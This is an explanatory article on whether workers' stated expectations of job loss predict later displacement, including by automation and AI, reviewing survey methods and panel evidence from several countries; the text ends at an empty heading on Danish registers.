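# Do workers' own expectations of job loss predict displacement by automation and AI?

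## What a job-loss expectation is and how to test it

A job-loss expectation is a worker's estimate of how likely they are to lose their job. When the worker gives it as a number, usually from 0 to 100%, economists call it a subjective job-loss probability. The period it covers, most often the next 12 months, is its horizon. Mueller and Spinnewijn (2022), in *Expectations Data, Labor Market and Job Search*, list surveys from the United States, Britain, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark that include a version of the question. Many of these are panel surveys, in which interviewers return to the same people, so researchers can compare an expectation with the later outcome. Economists have used the answers to study saving, job search and the demand for unemployment insurance. Pollsters now also ask workers about automation and artificial intelligence (AI). Whether those answers help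 predict who will lose a job depends on the exact question and on how researchers check the answers.

### Four questions that sound alike

Pollsters who report that workers fear for their jobs may have asked them to estimate the probability just described, to say how worried they feel, or to forecast what will happen in their industry or in the whole economy.

How much people worry about losing their job can differ from how likely they think it is. A nurse with no savings may worry a lot even if she puts the chance at 2%, while a young programmer who puts it at 30% may worry little. Dominitz and Manski (1996), in *Perceptions of Economic Insecurity*, raised this objection to the standard polls of their day, drawing on research into fear of crime, where perceived risk and emotional response need not match. They also objected to questions about vague outcomes. A New York Times poll had asked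 people how economically secure they felt, which left each person to decide what security meant and whom to compare themselves with.

Forecasts for an industry or an economy are flawed in a different way, because they can come true without anything happening to the person who made them. In an experiment, Roth and Wohlfahrt (2018) gave some respondents a recession forecast from a very pessimistic forecaster and others one from a very optimistic forecaster, then measured expectations about national unemployment and about the respondent's own situation separately. This let them test whether pessimism about the country spreads to one's own job, and anyone reading a poll on AI should also treat that as an open question.

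The event being predicted needs as careful a definition as the wording of the question. Job loss differs from unemployment, since a worker who loses a job may start another within days, while one who quits may spend months looking. Displacement is job loss that occurs because the employer no longer needs that person to do the work, so it excludes dismissal for misconduct. Displacement by a technology is narrower still, and often hard to identify even afterwards, since a firm may buy translation software in the same month that it loses its largest client. Software can also reduce the number of jobs in a department without anyone there losing one, if the employer doesn't replace people who leave. The usual survey question covers job loss from every cause, so even a perfectly accurate answer would not show how much of the risk comes from AI.

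### Why economists ask for a number

The older way to measure expectations of job loss is to have workers choose a phrase. Interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, offer four options for the chance of losing one's job in the next twelve months, from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued against this method because people attach different chances to the same phrase, which makes two workers' answers incomparable, and because four options are too coarse to express much. If workers give a probability instead, the scale is fixed, and a researcher can check the answer for consistency with the person's other answers and compare it with how often the event happens.

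Manski illustrated this loss of information before the 2000 American presidential election by having an interviewer ask 50 people in Evanston, Illinois, both kinds of question about whether they would vote. Of the ten who said they would "probably" vote, one gave the chance as 40% and six gave it as 100%. A question that only asks which outcome is likelier loses even more information. Suppose 5% of workers say they are more likely than not to lose their job. Each of them may have in mind any chance from 50% to 100%, and everybody else any chance from 0 to 50%, so the average expected risk could lie anywhere between 2.5% and 52.5%. Manski derived such bounds for election polls, and the same arithmetic applies to jobs.

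In 1994 Dominitz and Manski began the Survey of Economic Expectations, a national telephone survey that ran until 2002. Interviewers explained the percent scale, practised it with a question about rain tomorrow, and then asked people with jobs for "the percent chance that you will lose your job" in the next 12 months. Manski and Straub (1999), in *Worker Perceptions of Job Insecurity in the Mid-1990s*, analysed about 3,600 workers interviewed up to early 1998. The mean answer was 14.7% and the median 5%. A quarter of workers answered 0%, and a quarter answered 20% or more. Black workers gave probabilities nearly double those of white workers. Age, schooling, sex, race, type of employer and year together explained only a small part of the differences between people. The remaining differences may reflect things workers know about their own jobs that surveys don't record, but random answers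 would produce the same pattern, and the interviewers did not go back to find out who had lost a job.

They also asked about the chance that the next job would be at least as good as the current one. Manski combines the two answers into a measure of job insecurity, L × (100 − S)/100, where L is the stated chance of losing the job and S is the stated chance of finding one at least as good. On this measure, a worker who answers 20 and 60 has an 8% chance of ending up worse off. Older workers thought they were less likely than younger ones to lose their jobs, but also less likely to find one as good, and the combined measure did not vary with age.

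In the 1994 and 1995 interviews, 98% of labour-force participants gave valid answers, although sceptics had told Manski that people would refuse such questions or answer only 0, 50 or 100. People also use the whole scale, mostly in steps of five, with finer steps near the ends. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, found that about half of the respondents to a large American panel gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. In the working-paper version, they replace each answer with an interval whose width depends on how coarsely that person rounds.

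The sceptics were partly right, because answers do cluster at 0 and, to a lesser degree, at 50. Respondents can hardly mean zero literally. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, points out that someone who truly saw no risk would bet any sum on keeping the job. Most zeros are presumably small risks that the respondent has rounded down. The 50s distort averages more. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, trace the excess to people using the phrase "fifty-fifty" to mean that they do not know. If one worker in twenty answers 50 for that reason and would otherwise have said 5, the average rises by more than two points. Error near the bottom of the scale also tends to raise averages, because a worker whose real estimate is 1% can overstate it by ten points but cannot understate it by ten.

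### Four tests

Z is the worker's stated probability of losing the job within the horizon, and the outcome U is 1 if the worker loses it in that time and 0 if not.

Calibration compares the average of Z with the share of workers for whom U is 1. Manski notes that this comparison assumes outcomes are independent across people, with no common shock. An unforeseeable recession will make sensible answers look too low, so a single year is weak evidence for or against calibration.

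The predictive slope, β in the equation U = α + βZ, is the rise in the actual job-loss rate, in percentage points, that goes with a one-point rise in the stated probability. A slope of 0 means the answers don't help rank workers by risk. Mueller and Spinnewijn warn that the slope can be below 1 even when workers judge their risk correctly, because random error in the answers lowers it, as does a mismatch between the event in the question and the event in the data. If workers' real beliefs were exactly right but half of the variation in their answers were noise, the slope would be 0.5.

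The test for private information adds recorded characteristics X to the equation, U = α + βZ + ΓX, and checks whether β stays above zero. Hendren ran it to study a problem for insurers. An insurer can set premiums by industry, occupation, wage, age and tenure, but if workers still know more than the insurer does, those about to lose their jobs will buy the policy and the insurer will lose money. Similarly, workers' answers are useful to a forecaster who already has employment records only if they add information missing from those records.

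The remaining test compares the average answer in each month or year with the job-loss or unemployment rate, to see whether the answers change before the rate does or only afterwards.

These tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 workers, 800 put their risk of job loss at 5%, and 3% of those 800 lose their jobs. The other 200 put their risk at 50%, and 12% of them lose their jobs.

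| Stated risk | Workers | Job losers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 24 | 3% |
| 50% | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Mean: 14% | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

Calibration is poor, with a mean stated risk of 14% against a realised rate of 4.8%. The most fearful fifth of workers state a 50% risk and 12% of them lose their jobs, while the rest state a 5% risk and 3% lose theirs. Realised risk therefore rises by only 0.2 percentage points for each point of stated risk. Stated risk still helps identify who will lose their jobs, because the fearful fifth face four times the risk of the rest and account for half of the job losers. But they greatly overestimate their own risk, since 176 of the 200 workers in this group keep their jobs.

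The table cannot show whether the workers have private information. If the 200 are exactly the workers on temporary contracts, a forecaster could have identified them from an employer's records, and their answers add nothing. If temporary contracts and every other recorded trait are equally common in both groups, the forecaster could learn of the difference in risk only from the workers' answers.

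If a downturn doubles both loss rates the following year while everybody repeats last year's answer, the slope rises to 0.4. Calibration also improves, because the realised rate of 9.6% is closer to the unchanged average answer of 14%. The workers have become better forecasters by both measures, even though they did not notice the downturn. Conversely, if all 1,000 workers read about coming layoffs and raise their answers by five points, the average may rise before unemployment does, but the answers are no better than before at distinguishing workers who will lose their jobs from those who won't.

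Among the American employees in Hendren's data, who were under 65 and mostly over 50, the mean stated risk of job loss was 15.7%, but only 3.1% lost their jobs involuntarily within 12 months. With demographic and job characteristics held constant, the slope of actual job loss on stated risk was 0.084, which is small but more than twelve times its standard error. The answers were poorly calibrated but contained private information, so Hendren treats them as "noisy and potentially biased measures" of belief, not as the beliefs themselves.

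How badly workers fail on calibration depends a good deal on what the researcher counts as the event.

| Study | Workers | Mean stated risk | Realised rate | Event counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominitz and Manski | US labour force, 1994 | 15% (men), 21% (women) | 18% (men and women alike) | Any time in the past year without a job and looking for one |
| Mueller and Spinnewijn | US workers aged 20–65, 2013–2020 | 14.8% | 10.3% | Not employed at a later interview, scaled from 3 months to 12 |
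| Hendren | US employees under 65, mostly over 50 | 15.7% | 3.1% | Involuntary loss of the job |

The average stated expectations are similar, but the realised rates differ sixfold. Age is probably not the main reason, because Hendren finds a layoff and firing rate of 2.8% in another American panel with a mean age of 41. The close match in the first row is particularly suspect because the realised rate comes from a new sample in 1995 and includes people who had quit or had only just begun to look for work. Dominitz and Manski also assigned a probability of 100% to respondents who were already unemployed. Under the strictest of the three definitions, which is also the closest to displacement, workers overstate their risk about fivefold.

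Early evidence suggests that workers' expectations don't predict the timing of job loss well. Du, Monninger and colleagues (2025) find that average expectations adjust slowly and only partly to current job risk. In Mueller and Spinnewijn's data, the average stated risk did not change in 2020, when job loss reached unprecedented levels, although hardly anyone surveyed in January or February could have foreseen the job losses that began in March.

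### Two readings of fear about AI

The suspicion that job fears come from newspapers predates the present debate. In early 1996, the New York Times ran a week-long series on the downsizing of America and Business Week put economic anxiety on its cover, but regular consumer confidence surveys showed no general rise in insecurity. Dominitz and Manski offered two explanations: either the reported rise was "media hype" in an election year, or the surveys were poorly suited to measuring it. Later data favour the first explanation, at least for workers' own jobs. Manski and Straub found that workers perceived less job insecurity in 1996 and 1997 than in the two years before, so in this one episode their stated probabilities did not follow the headlines.

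Workers' fears of AI can be read in the same two ways. One is that workers have seen evidence of a threat to their jobs, such as their employer testing a system on their tasks or no longer hiring juniors. If so, the risk they report should vary with their real risk. It should be higher where the technology is already in use and, within an occupation, higher for people whose own tasks it can do. Workers who report a high risk should also later lose their jobs more often than colleagues with the same recorded characteristics.

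The other reading is that the answers track media salience, meaning how prominent AI is in the news, regardless of how AI affects the person answering. If so, fear should rise and fall together across occupations, among roofers as well as copywriters. People should also fear more for other workers than for themselves, because they can learn about the labour market from the news but not about their own jobs. Researchers can measure this as a personal–societal gap, the difference between the share of people who expect harm to workers in general and the share who expect it for themselves.

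None of these signs is conclusive on its own. Expectations of job loss could rise in every occupation at once because workers are responding correctly to a technology that threatens them all. Workers in occupations with a high exposure score (a rating of how many of an occupation's tasks a technology could do or speed up) may be more afraid only because they have read the ratings, in which case their answers add nothing a forecaster couldn't look up. A personal–societal gap can also be rational. If AI were certain to displace one worker in ten, and everybody knew which one, the other nine would be right to expect harm to workers in general but none to themselves.

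## Panel surveys that follow workers after they answer

In the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, economists have compared workers' expectations of job loss with what later happened to their jobs. None of these studies separated jobs lost to technology from other losses, so their results serve as a benchmark for judging fears of AI.

### Who answered and what counted as job loss

Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, made the first comparison of workers' stated risk with later job loss using the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans over 50 and their spouses. Among older men, stated risk helped predict job loss even after controlling for standard demographic traits. Hendren used the same survey up to 2013, with 26,640 answers from employees under 65 in 3,467 households. At the next interview, about two years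 later, the employees reported whether they still had the same job and, if not, when and why they had left. Hendren excluded quits and retirements.

*Job Insecurity and Wages* (Campbell, Carruth and colleagues, 2007) used two British surveys in which workers answered in phrases instead of percentages. In the British Household Panel Survey, about 5,100 workers in 1996 and 6,000 in 1997 rated how likely they were to become unemployed in the next 12 months. The 2001 Skills Survey included a similar question, and 3,244 people replied to a postal follow-up about 15 months later. The outcome in both was a spell of unemployment, so a worker who lost one job and went straight to another counted as safe, and someone who quit and then found no work could count as a correct prediction.

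Dickerson and Green (2009), in *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity*, compared Germany with Australia. Interviewers for the German Socio-Economic Panel asked workers how likely they were to lose their job in the next two years. Interviewers for the Household, Income and Labour Dynamics in Australia (HILDA) survey asked for the per cent chance of losing it in the next 12 months, and explained that this included an employer not renewing a contract. For both countries, Dickerson and Green counted dismissals, closures and the end of temporary jobs as job loss. For Germany, they counted losses in the calendar year of the interview and the year after, so the German figures can include a loss shortly before the interview and miss one at the very end of the two-year period.

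Penrose and La Cava also used the Australian survey in *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending*, a 2021 Reserve Bank of Australia paper. They followed workers from 2001 to 2019 and counted only dismissals and redundancies as job loss. They describe this measure as a perfect match for the survey question, but it is narrower, because a worker who correctly foresees the end of a contract counts as wrong. McGuinness, Wooden and Hahn used the same survey in *Job Insecurity and Future Labour Market Outcomes*, which they published in 2014 as *The Perceived Probability of Job Loss and Future Labour Market Outcomes*.

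In all these studies, workers reported what had happened to their own jobs. Researchers in the Netherlands have since checked such answers against official employment records.

### How often fearful workers lost their jobs

German workers on average put their risk of losing their job within two years at 21.4%, and 9.7% lost their jobs. Australian workers put their risk within one year at 10.1%, and 4.9% lost their jobs. Workers in both countries overstated the risk about twofold. Dickerson and Green also give the rate of job loss for each level of stated risk. Germans chose from an eleven-point scale, while Australians could give any whole number, and the table groups their answers to the nearest ten.

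| Stated risk | Germany: lost job within two years | Australia: lost job within one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| 30% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 12.0% |
| 60% | 17.5% | 10.3% |
| 70% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 80% | 24.1% | 15.6% |
| 90% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| 100% | 42.2% | 35.9% |

The rate of job loss rises with nearly every step up in the stated probability in Germany and, less smoothly, in Australia, where few people gave answers between 50 and 100. Fewer than half of the Germans who said they were certain to lose their job did lose it, though they lost it seven times as often as those who answered 0. The rate jumps by 17 or 18 percentage points between answers of 90 and 100, probably because some of those who answer 100 have already been given notice or know when their contract ends.

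Workers at the bottom of the scale make the opposite mistake and underestimate their risk. About 42% of Germans answered 0, and 5.9% of them lost their jobs, so about a quarter of all Germans who lost their jobs had answered 0. Hendren finds that 1.9% of the older Americans who answered 0 lost their jobs within a year, compared with 3.1% of the whole sample. An answer of 0 indicates a lower risk than average, though in Germany no lower than an answer of 10.

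In Britain too, workers who thought unemployment more likely were more likely to experience it. In the household panel, about 2% of those who answered "very unlikely" became unemployed by the next interview. Among those who answered "very likely", 18% did so after the 1996 interviews and 11% after the 1997 interviews. In the Skills Survey the corresponding rates were 5% and 33%, and the rate for people who answered "evens" was 13%. Campbell and colleagues had only about a hundred workers in each of the most fearful groups, so the rates for those groups are imprecise. The Skills Survey also gave people three more months in which to become unemployed. Verbal answers do not allow an exact test of calibration, but if "very likely" means more likely than not, British workers overstated their risk too.

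### What an answer adds to the records

Hendren's test for private information gave a predictive slope of 0.084 after controlling for industry, occupation, wage, time in the job, age, sex, region and year. If two workers match on these characteristics but one answers 0 and the other 50, their actual risk therefore differs by about four percentage points. For a worker with average characteristics, the slope implies a risk of roughly 1.8% at an answer of 0, 6% at 50 and 10% at 100.

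The slope changes little with the controls Hendren uses. It is 0.096 with demographic traits alone and 0.082 when he adds medical conditions to the full list of controls. Across groups divided by age, wage and time in the job, it stays between about 0.07 and 0.10. Among workers with at least five years in the job it is 0.075, whereas it would be close to zero if they knew no more than their employment record showed.

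Penrose and La Cava find a steeper slope in Australia, 0.18 without controls and 0.17 with controls that include age, education, time in the job and industry. With a logit model, which keeps every predicted risk between 0 and 100%, the slope is 0.09. They summarise the range as 0.10 to 0.18. Part of the difference from Hendren's figure may be due to the age of the American sample and its lower rate of job loss, since the slope tends to be flatter when the event is rarer.

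All of these slopes could still reflect temperament, perhaps because anxious people both give high answers and hold insecure jobs. Economists can check this with fixed effects, a method that compares each worker only with himself or herself in other years. It removes the influence of everything about a person that stays the same, whether or not the survey recorded it. With this method, Penrose and La Cava's slope falls only from 0.17 to 0.15, and Hendren's from 0.084 to about 0.07. Dickerson and Green's estimates, from a logit version of the method, also imply that when a worker's answer is ten points above his or her usual level, the odds of losing the job are about 19% higher in Germany and 23% higher in Australia. Workers' answers therefore rise when their own risk rises, which stable differences in personality could not produce.

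Another explanation is that people know when their temporary contracts end, which employers already have on record. This explains some of the German result, where the effect of stated risk shrinks by about a fifth once Dickerson and Green control for contract type, recent unemployment and the other characteristics in their data. It cannot explain why job loss rises with stated risk in Penrose and La Cava's data, because they do not count the end of a contract as a job loss. Among the British workers who thought unemployment "likely" or "very likely", 77% had permanent contracts.

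Campbell and colleagues measure how much workers' answers add to the records by predicting unemployment from the records alone, the answers alone, and both together. They compare the models' fit using pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model no better than the average rate and rises as the fit improves.

| Survey | Records only | Answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household panel, 1996–97 | 0.141 | 0.053 | 0.181 |
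| Household panel, 1997–98 | 0.130 | 0.043 | 0.156 |
| Skills Survey, 2001–02 | 0.085 | 0.087 | 0.154 |

The records include past unemployment, contract type, time in the job, education and the level of local unemployment or changes in it. In the Skills Survey, a single question predicted unemployment as well as all of these together. In the household panel, which had a fuller history of each person's past unemployment, the question did less well alone, but adding it to the records still improved the fit by a fifth or more. How much a worker's answer improves a forecast therefore depends on how good the forecaster's records are.

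Insurers have also encountered this private information. Hendren notes that an American firm called PayCheck Guardian began selling unemployment insurance in 2008 and stopped in 2009, when industry consultants warned that buyers "know their situation better than an insurance company might". He calculates from workers' answers that buyers would, on average, have to pay at least 77% more than a fair premium to cover the cost of the higher-risk workers who would also sign up. He estimates that most would be willing to pay only a much smaller markup.

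### A weak relation or a strong one

Dickerson and Green describe expectations and later job loss as "strongly correlated" in both of their countries. McGuinness and colleagues describe expectations in Australia as "only weakly related" both to job separations outside the worker's control and to moves into unemployment or out of the labour force. Both teams used HILDA, so differences in country or survey question can hardly explain the disagreement. Penrose and La Cava, who use a longer run of the same survey, cite both papers as evidence that workers can partly predict job loss, but describe the effect as small.

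Their figures show how all three descriptions can be fair. With 114,822 answers, the slope of 0.18 is 34 times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. Yet stated risk accounts for only 3% of the variation in who loses a job. This measure is always low for a rare yes-or-no outcome, because even a worker with a true risk of 12% will usually keep the job. It would also be just under 3% in the previous section's invented example, where the most fearful fifth of workers faced four times the risk of everybody else.

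The standard errors in Dickerson and Green's tables can be used to estimate how many Australian workers gave each answer. By this estimate, roughly half of those who lost their jobs had put the risk below 15%. Workers who had put it at 95% or more made up about 2% of the sample and around 13% of those who lost their jobs. They lost their jobs several times as often as average, but most job losses were among workers who had reported a lower risk.

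McGuinness and colleagues also found that intentions to quit were strongly related to quitting, which is a demanding comparison for forecasts of dismissal. Workers decide whether to quit, but employers decide whether to dismiss them, and almost any forecast of someone else's decision will look weak beside a person's own plans. The disagreement is therefore about what counts as a strong relationship. Stated risk can sort workers into groups with different rates of job loss, but it is a poor predictor of what will happen to an individual worker.

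### Phrases and percentages

Researchers can use the German panel to test whether percentages, which Manski preferred, predict job loss better than phrases do. In 1999 the interviewers kept the wording of their question but replaced the answers "definitely", "probably", "probably not" and "definitely not" with a scale from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

Dickerson and Green compared the two scales on 6,696 people who answered in both 1998 and 1999. With the same background information in each model, the pseudo-R² was 0.038 with the phrases and 0.062 with the numbers. The numbers' advantage may be smaller than this suggests, because anyone who correctly foresaw a job loss in 1998 and was still out of work in 1999 was not asked again, and so dropped out of the comparison. This removes some of the best predictions made with the phrases. The outcomes also come from different years. At the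 extremes, the scales performed alike. Of those who had answered "definitely", 42% lost their jobs, the same share as among those who later answered 100.

More precise answers did not improve the predictions, which became very slightly better when Dickerson and Green rounded Australian answers such as 67% to the nearest ten. Some respondents also misunderstood the question. In 5.3% of cases, the stated chances of losing the job and of leaving it voluntarily added up to more than 100%, even though a person can't leave the same job both ways. In 305 cases, the worker was certain of both. Dickerson and Green recommend offering a fixed set of percentages, with smaller steps below 20%, where most answers fall.

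### Why workers overstate the risk

Workers' stated risk of job loss may exceed the actual rate because some who judge their risk correctly quit before they are dismissed. They then appear in the data as people who feared a loss that never came. Dickerson and Green tested this in Australia, where an average of 17.2% of workers quit each year. A rise of one percentage point in stated risk went with a rise of only 0.04 points in the quit rate. At the average stated risk of 10.1%, that amounts to about 0.4 points of extra quitting. Even if all of those workers would otherwise have been dismissed, this would explain less than a tenth of the 5.2-point gap between stated and actual risk. Penrose and La Cava also reject pre-emptive quitting as the explanation, and Campbell and colleagues report that Stephens found little evidence of it among older American men.

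The Australian workers overestimated their risk of job loss even if the second year after they answered is counted. Another 1.9% lost their jobs that year, which would bring the two-year total to 6.8%, still well below what workers had expected for the first year alone.

Penrose and La Cava mention another way a correct fear of job loss could prevent the loss. A worker who feels at risk may work harder and so persuade the employer to keep them. Penrose and La Cava do not test this, and it would be hard to test with a survey that records only what the worker says.

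Errors in answering, which push the average up when the event is rare, explain more of the overstatement. In the Australian data, using the same estimate of group sizes as before, about 6% of workers gave an answer close to 50, and 12% of those lost their jobs. Another 2% answered 95 or more, and 36% of those lost their jobs. If each group's answers had matched its actual rate of job loss, the average answer would have been about 3.6 points lower, so these 8% of workers account for around two-thirds of the overstatement.

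Many of the 50s probably mean "I don't know", as Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found in other surveys. But some are informative, because 12% of the people who answered 50 lost their jobs, more than twice the average rate of 4.9%. The rate would be about the same if one in six of them faced an even chance of losing their job and the rest faced the average risk. Some of the 100s also seem to be misunderstandings, since 305 workers said they were certain both to quit and to lose their job. Penrose and La Cava allowed separately for answers of 0, 50 and 100 and found that the predictive slope did not depend on them.

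Penrose and La Cava also consider what psychologists call conservatism, the tendency to overstate small probabilities and understate large ones. If conservatism fully explained workers' errors, those at higher risk would overstate their risk less. Penrose and La Cava find that they overstate it more, and take this as partial evidence against conservatism. The test is not very strong, because the estimate of each worker's true risk is based partly on the worker's own answer, so workers who exaggerate their risk will tend to appear to be at higher risk.

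The remaining possibility is that workers really are too pessimistic. Most Australian workers overstate their risk year after year, some persistently understate it, and the average error changes with the state of the economy. Those who overstate their chance of losing a job are also more likely to underestimate their chance of finding one when they are out of work. This may reflect a generally pessimistic temperament, but Penrose and La Cava stress that the correlation is small.

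Australian workers are too pessimistic about losing a job but too optimistic about replacing it, so general pessimism doesn't explain their expectations well. Among those who lost their jobs, the average expected chance that the next one would be at least as good was 67%, but only 48% found such a job by Dickerson and Green's measure. The measure is harsh because it counts anyone without a comparable wage by the following year as a failure, while the question was about the job that the person would "eventually find". Still, Penrose and La Cava also find that unemployed Australians are too optimistic about finding work.

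Campbell and colleagues speculate that workers may overestimate their risk of dismissal because they feel they cannot control it. People tend to exaggerate dangers they cannot control, such as a plane crash, and to play down those they believe they can, such as a crash in their own car. This tendency would also explain workers' optimism about finding a new job, which depends more on their own efforts.

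Vivid examples of unemployment may make workers more afraid of losing their own jobs. In the British panel, having a closest friend out of work raised the share of workers who thought their own unemployment "likely" or "very likely" by 4.7 percentage points in 1996 and 6.5 in 1997, other things equal. Concern about unemployment in society at large also raised it, although workers' fears for their own jobs could have caused that concern. Campbell and colleagues did not test whether workers with unemployed friends went on to lose their own jobs more often. A friend's unemployment may have been a sign of real risk in the local labour market or only a reminder that people lose their jobs.

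Household behavior offers a check on whether workers believe their own answers. Hendren finds that the spouses of Americans who put their risk above 50% were about two percentage points more likely to have started work than the spouses of those who answered 0. This is a large difference, since only 3.9% of spouses started work between one interview and the next. The relation was just as strong when the worker kept the job. By contrast, Penrose and La Cava find only limited evidence that fear of job loss affects the spending of Australians who do not lose their jobs. Workers who truly believed their risk was twice as high as it was would have good reason to cut back. Together with the concentration of the error among people who answer 50 or 100, this makes mistakes in answering the likelier source of most of the overstatement, with real pessimism adding some.

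Some men who feared losing their jobs but kept them may have been right that their position was weak, and the weakness may have shown up in their pay instead. Campbell and colleagues found that British men who thought unemployment "very likely" had pay growth about 12% lower over the following year than those who thought it "very unlikely". The difference was about 7% among men who stayed in the same job, and there was no reliable difference for women.

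### How far ahead workers can see

Hendren measures when workers learn that they will lose their jobs by comparing their stated risk, at different times before the loss, with that of other people. Americans who lost their jobs within a year had stated an average risk of roughly 35%, against 15% for the others, a gap of 19.7 points. The gap would be 100 points if everybody knew a year in advance who would lose a job, and zero if nobody knew anything. By this measure, workers know about 20% of what there is to know a year ahead and learn the other 80% during that year.

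For people who lost their jobs in the second year after answering, the gap is 9.4 points. So workers have about a tenth of the information two years before the loss, and gain another tenth over the following year. The gap shrinks slowly for later losses, to about 5 points for those eight years away. Nobody can foresee a particular dismissal that far ahead, so the remaining gap is probably there because some people always work in less secure jobs and know it.

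The 80% estimate assumes that errors in workers' answers are unrelated to whether they later lose their jobs, an assumption Hendren calls "likely violated". On a scale from 0 to 100, a worker who is sure of being dismissed can err only downwards, and one who is sure of staying can err only upwards. Both errors narrow the gap between the answers of workers who lose their jobs and those who keep them. Workers may therefore know rather more than a fifth of the news in advance, but the estimate would have to be far off to overturn the finding that they learn most of it late.

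Household spending points to the same timing. In another American panel, with an average age of 41, Hendren finds that people who were about to become unemployed cut their food spending by 2.7% in the year before, while they were still working and their incomes had not fallen. Their food spending fell another 7% when they became unemployed. The early cut was about the same among people under 50, which suggests that the older workers in his main sample are not the only ones who foresee job loss.

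Dickerson and Green found that workers' expectations predicted job loss over a shorter period. In their Australian data, stated risk predicted losses in the first year well, but workers who lost their jobs in the second year had not initially given higher answers than those who kept theirs. The question covered only the next 12 months, so a worker who foresaw losing a job in 18 months should have left that out of the answer. The result is therefore better evidence of how closely workers keep to the period in the question than of how far ahead they can foresee job loss. It is also based on few cases.

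Penrose and La Cava use twelve more years of the same survey and do find earlier signs of job loss. When they compare each job loser's answers with the same person's answers in other years, expectations of job loss rise over the two years before the loss and return to their starting level one year after it. Dickerson and Green compared different people, so lasting differences in how people use the scale could have hidden a small rise of this kind.

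Fear of job loss also fades quickly when no job loss follows. Two-thirds of the British workers who thought unemployment likely or very likely in 1996 no longer did in 1997, and McGuinness and colleagues find that such fears carry over from year to year at a "highly diminishing rate". A year-old answer is therefore much less useful for forecasting. The German panel's question covered two years, the longest period of any of these questions, and the answers did predict job loss. However, Dickerson and Green do not say how much of that success came from the first year.

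## Survey answers matched to official employment records

Surveys that rely on workers to report their own job losses miss some of them. A worker may drop out before the next interview, forget a few weeks without work, or feel too embarrassed to mention a job loss. The periods may also differ, as when a worker estimates the risk for the next 12 months in June and an interviewer later asks about the calendar year. In *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances*, Pettinicchi and Vellekoop (2019) avoid most of these problems by using monthly payroll and benefit records, which cover people who stop answering surveys and let researchers count job losses in exactly the 12 months after each answer.

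More accurate data on job loss should make workers' expectations look more predictive. If a quarter of the people who lose a job report that they kept it, regardless of the risk they stated beforehand, the estimated slope of job loss on stated risk will be a quarter too low. Employment records remove this error, but not the errors in the stated probabilities. They also seldom include the reason a job ended, so a dismissal can look the same as a move to a better-paid job.

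### What counts as losing a job

Pettinicchi and Vellekoop linked two Dutch household panels to payroll records from every employer in the Netherlands. About 85% of the workers agreed to the link, which gave 19,670 answers from 6,151 households between 2010 and 2016. The records do not include occupations, so Pettinicchi and Vellekoop treat a job as a contract with an employer and count it as lost when the contract ends. This definition is broad for a country where about a quarter of employees had flexible contracts, such as fixed-term or agency ones.

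On average, Dutch workers put their risk of losing their job in the next 12 months at 17.7%. In that time, 21.9% of contracts ended. This includes 3.8% of workers who started a new contract with the same employer, 6.7% who went straight to a different employer and 3.8% who moved onto unemployment benefits. The remaining 7.6% left work in some other way, mostly for social assistance, disability insurance or no income at all. The workers' average estimate was slightly too low if every ended contract counts as a job loss, about right if new contracts with the same employer are excluded, and far too high if only moves onto unemployment benefits count.

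| Event counted as job loss | Share of workers | Mean stated risk divided by this share |
|---|---|---|
| Any end of a contract | 21.9% | 0.8 |
| Any end except a new contract with the same employer | 18.1% | 1.0 |
| Leaving work, with or without unemployment benefits | 11.4% | 1.6 |
| Moving onto unemployment benefits | 3.8% | 4.7 |

Dutch workers cannot claim unemployment benefits if they resign or are dismissed for misconduct, so the 3.8% includes few voluntary exits. It also excludes dismissed workers who found a new job at once or had worked too little to qualify. The 18.1% includes everyone who resigned for a better job, so its close match with the mean answer is evidence of good calibration only if almost nobody resigned. If Dutch workers overstated their risk twofold, as Australians did in Dickerson and Green's study, the true rate of involuntary job loss would be about 9%, which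 is consistent with these records.

Pettinicchi and Vellekoop also estimate how well stated risk predicts each kind of exit, holding constant age, education, wages, industry, local unemployment and the date. They report that a one-point rise in stated risk goes with a 0.89 percentage point rise in the chance that the contract ends and a 1.46 point rise in the chance of unemployment. These figures cannot be percentage points. The estimates count only each worker's first exit, so the effects on the four kinds of exit should add up to roughly the effect on any exit, but they add up to 2.26. An effect of 1.46 would also imply an unemployment risk well above 100% for a worker who answers 100.

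The figures are probably raw coefficients from a probit model. Converting them to changes in probability, using the average rate of each type of exit, gives effects that come much closer to adding up.

| Kind of exit | Published figure | Approximate rise in risk when the answer is ten points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Any end of a contract | 0.89 | 2.6 points |
| Unemployment benefits | 1.46 | 1.2 points |
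| New employer | 0.54 | 0.7 points |
| Other exit from work | 0.21 | 0.3 points |
| New contract, same employer | 0.05 | close to 0 |

On this reading, the predictive slope for any end of a contract is about 0.26, far below the nearly one-for-one relation that Pettinicchi and Vellekoop describe. It is still steeper than the slopes of 0.08 to 0.18 from American and Australian workers' own reports. Better records may explain some of the difference, but the end of a contract is also more common than a dismissal and easier to foresee. Pettinicchi and Vellekoop do not control for the type of contract.

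The answers predict unemployment best. Workers whose answers were ten points higher were about a third more likely to move onto benefits, a tenth more likely to move to a new employer, and about as likely to get a new contract with the same employer. Dutch workers therefore seem to have been thinking of something close to involuntary job loss. If so, the narrower definitions of job loss are a fairer test of how well calibrated their answers were, and by those definitions they overstated the risk.

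### Danish answers and Danish registers

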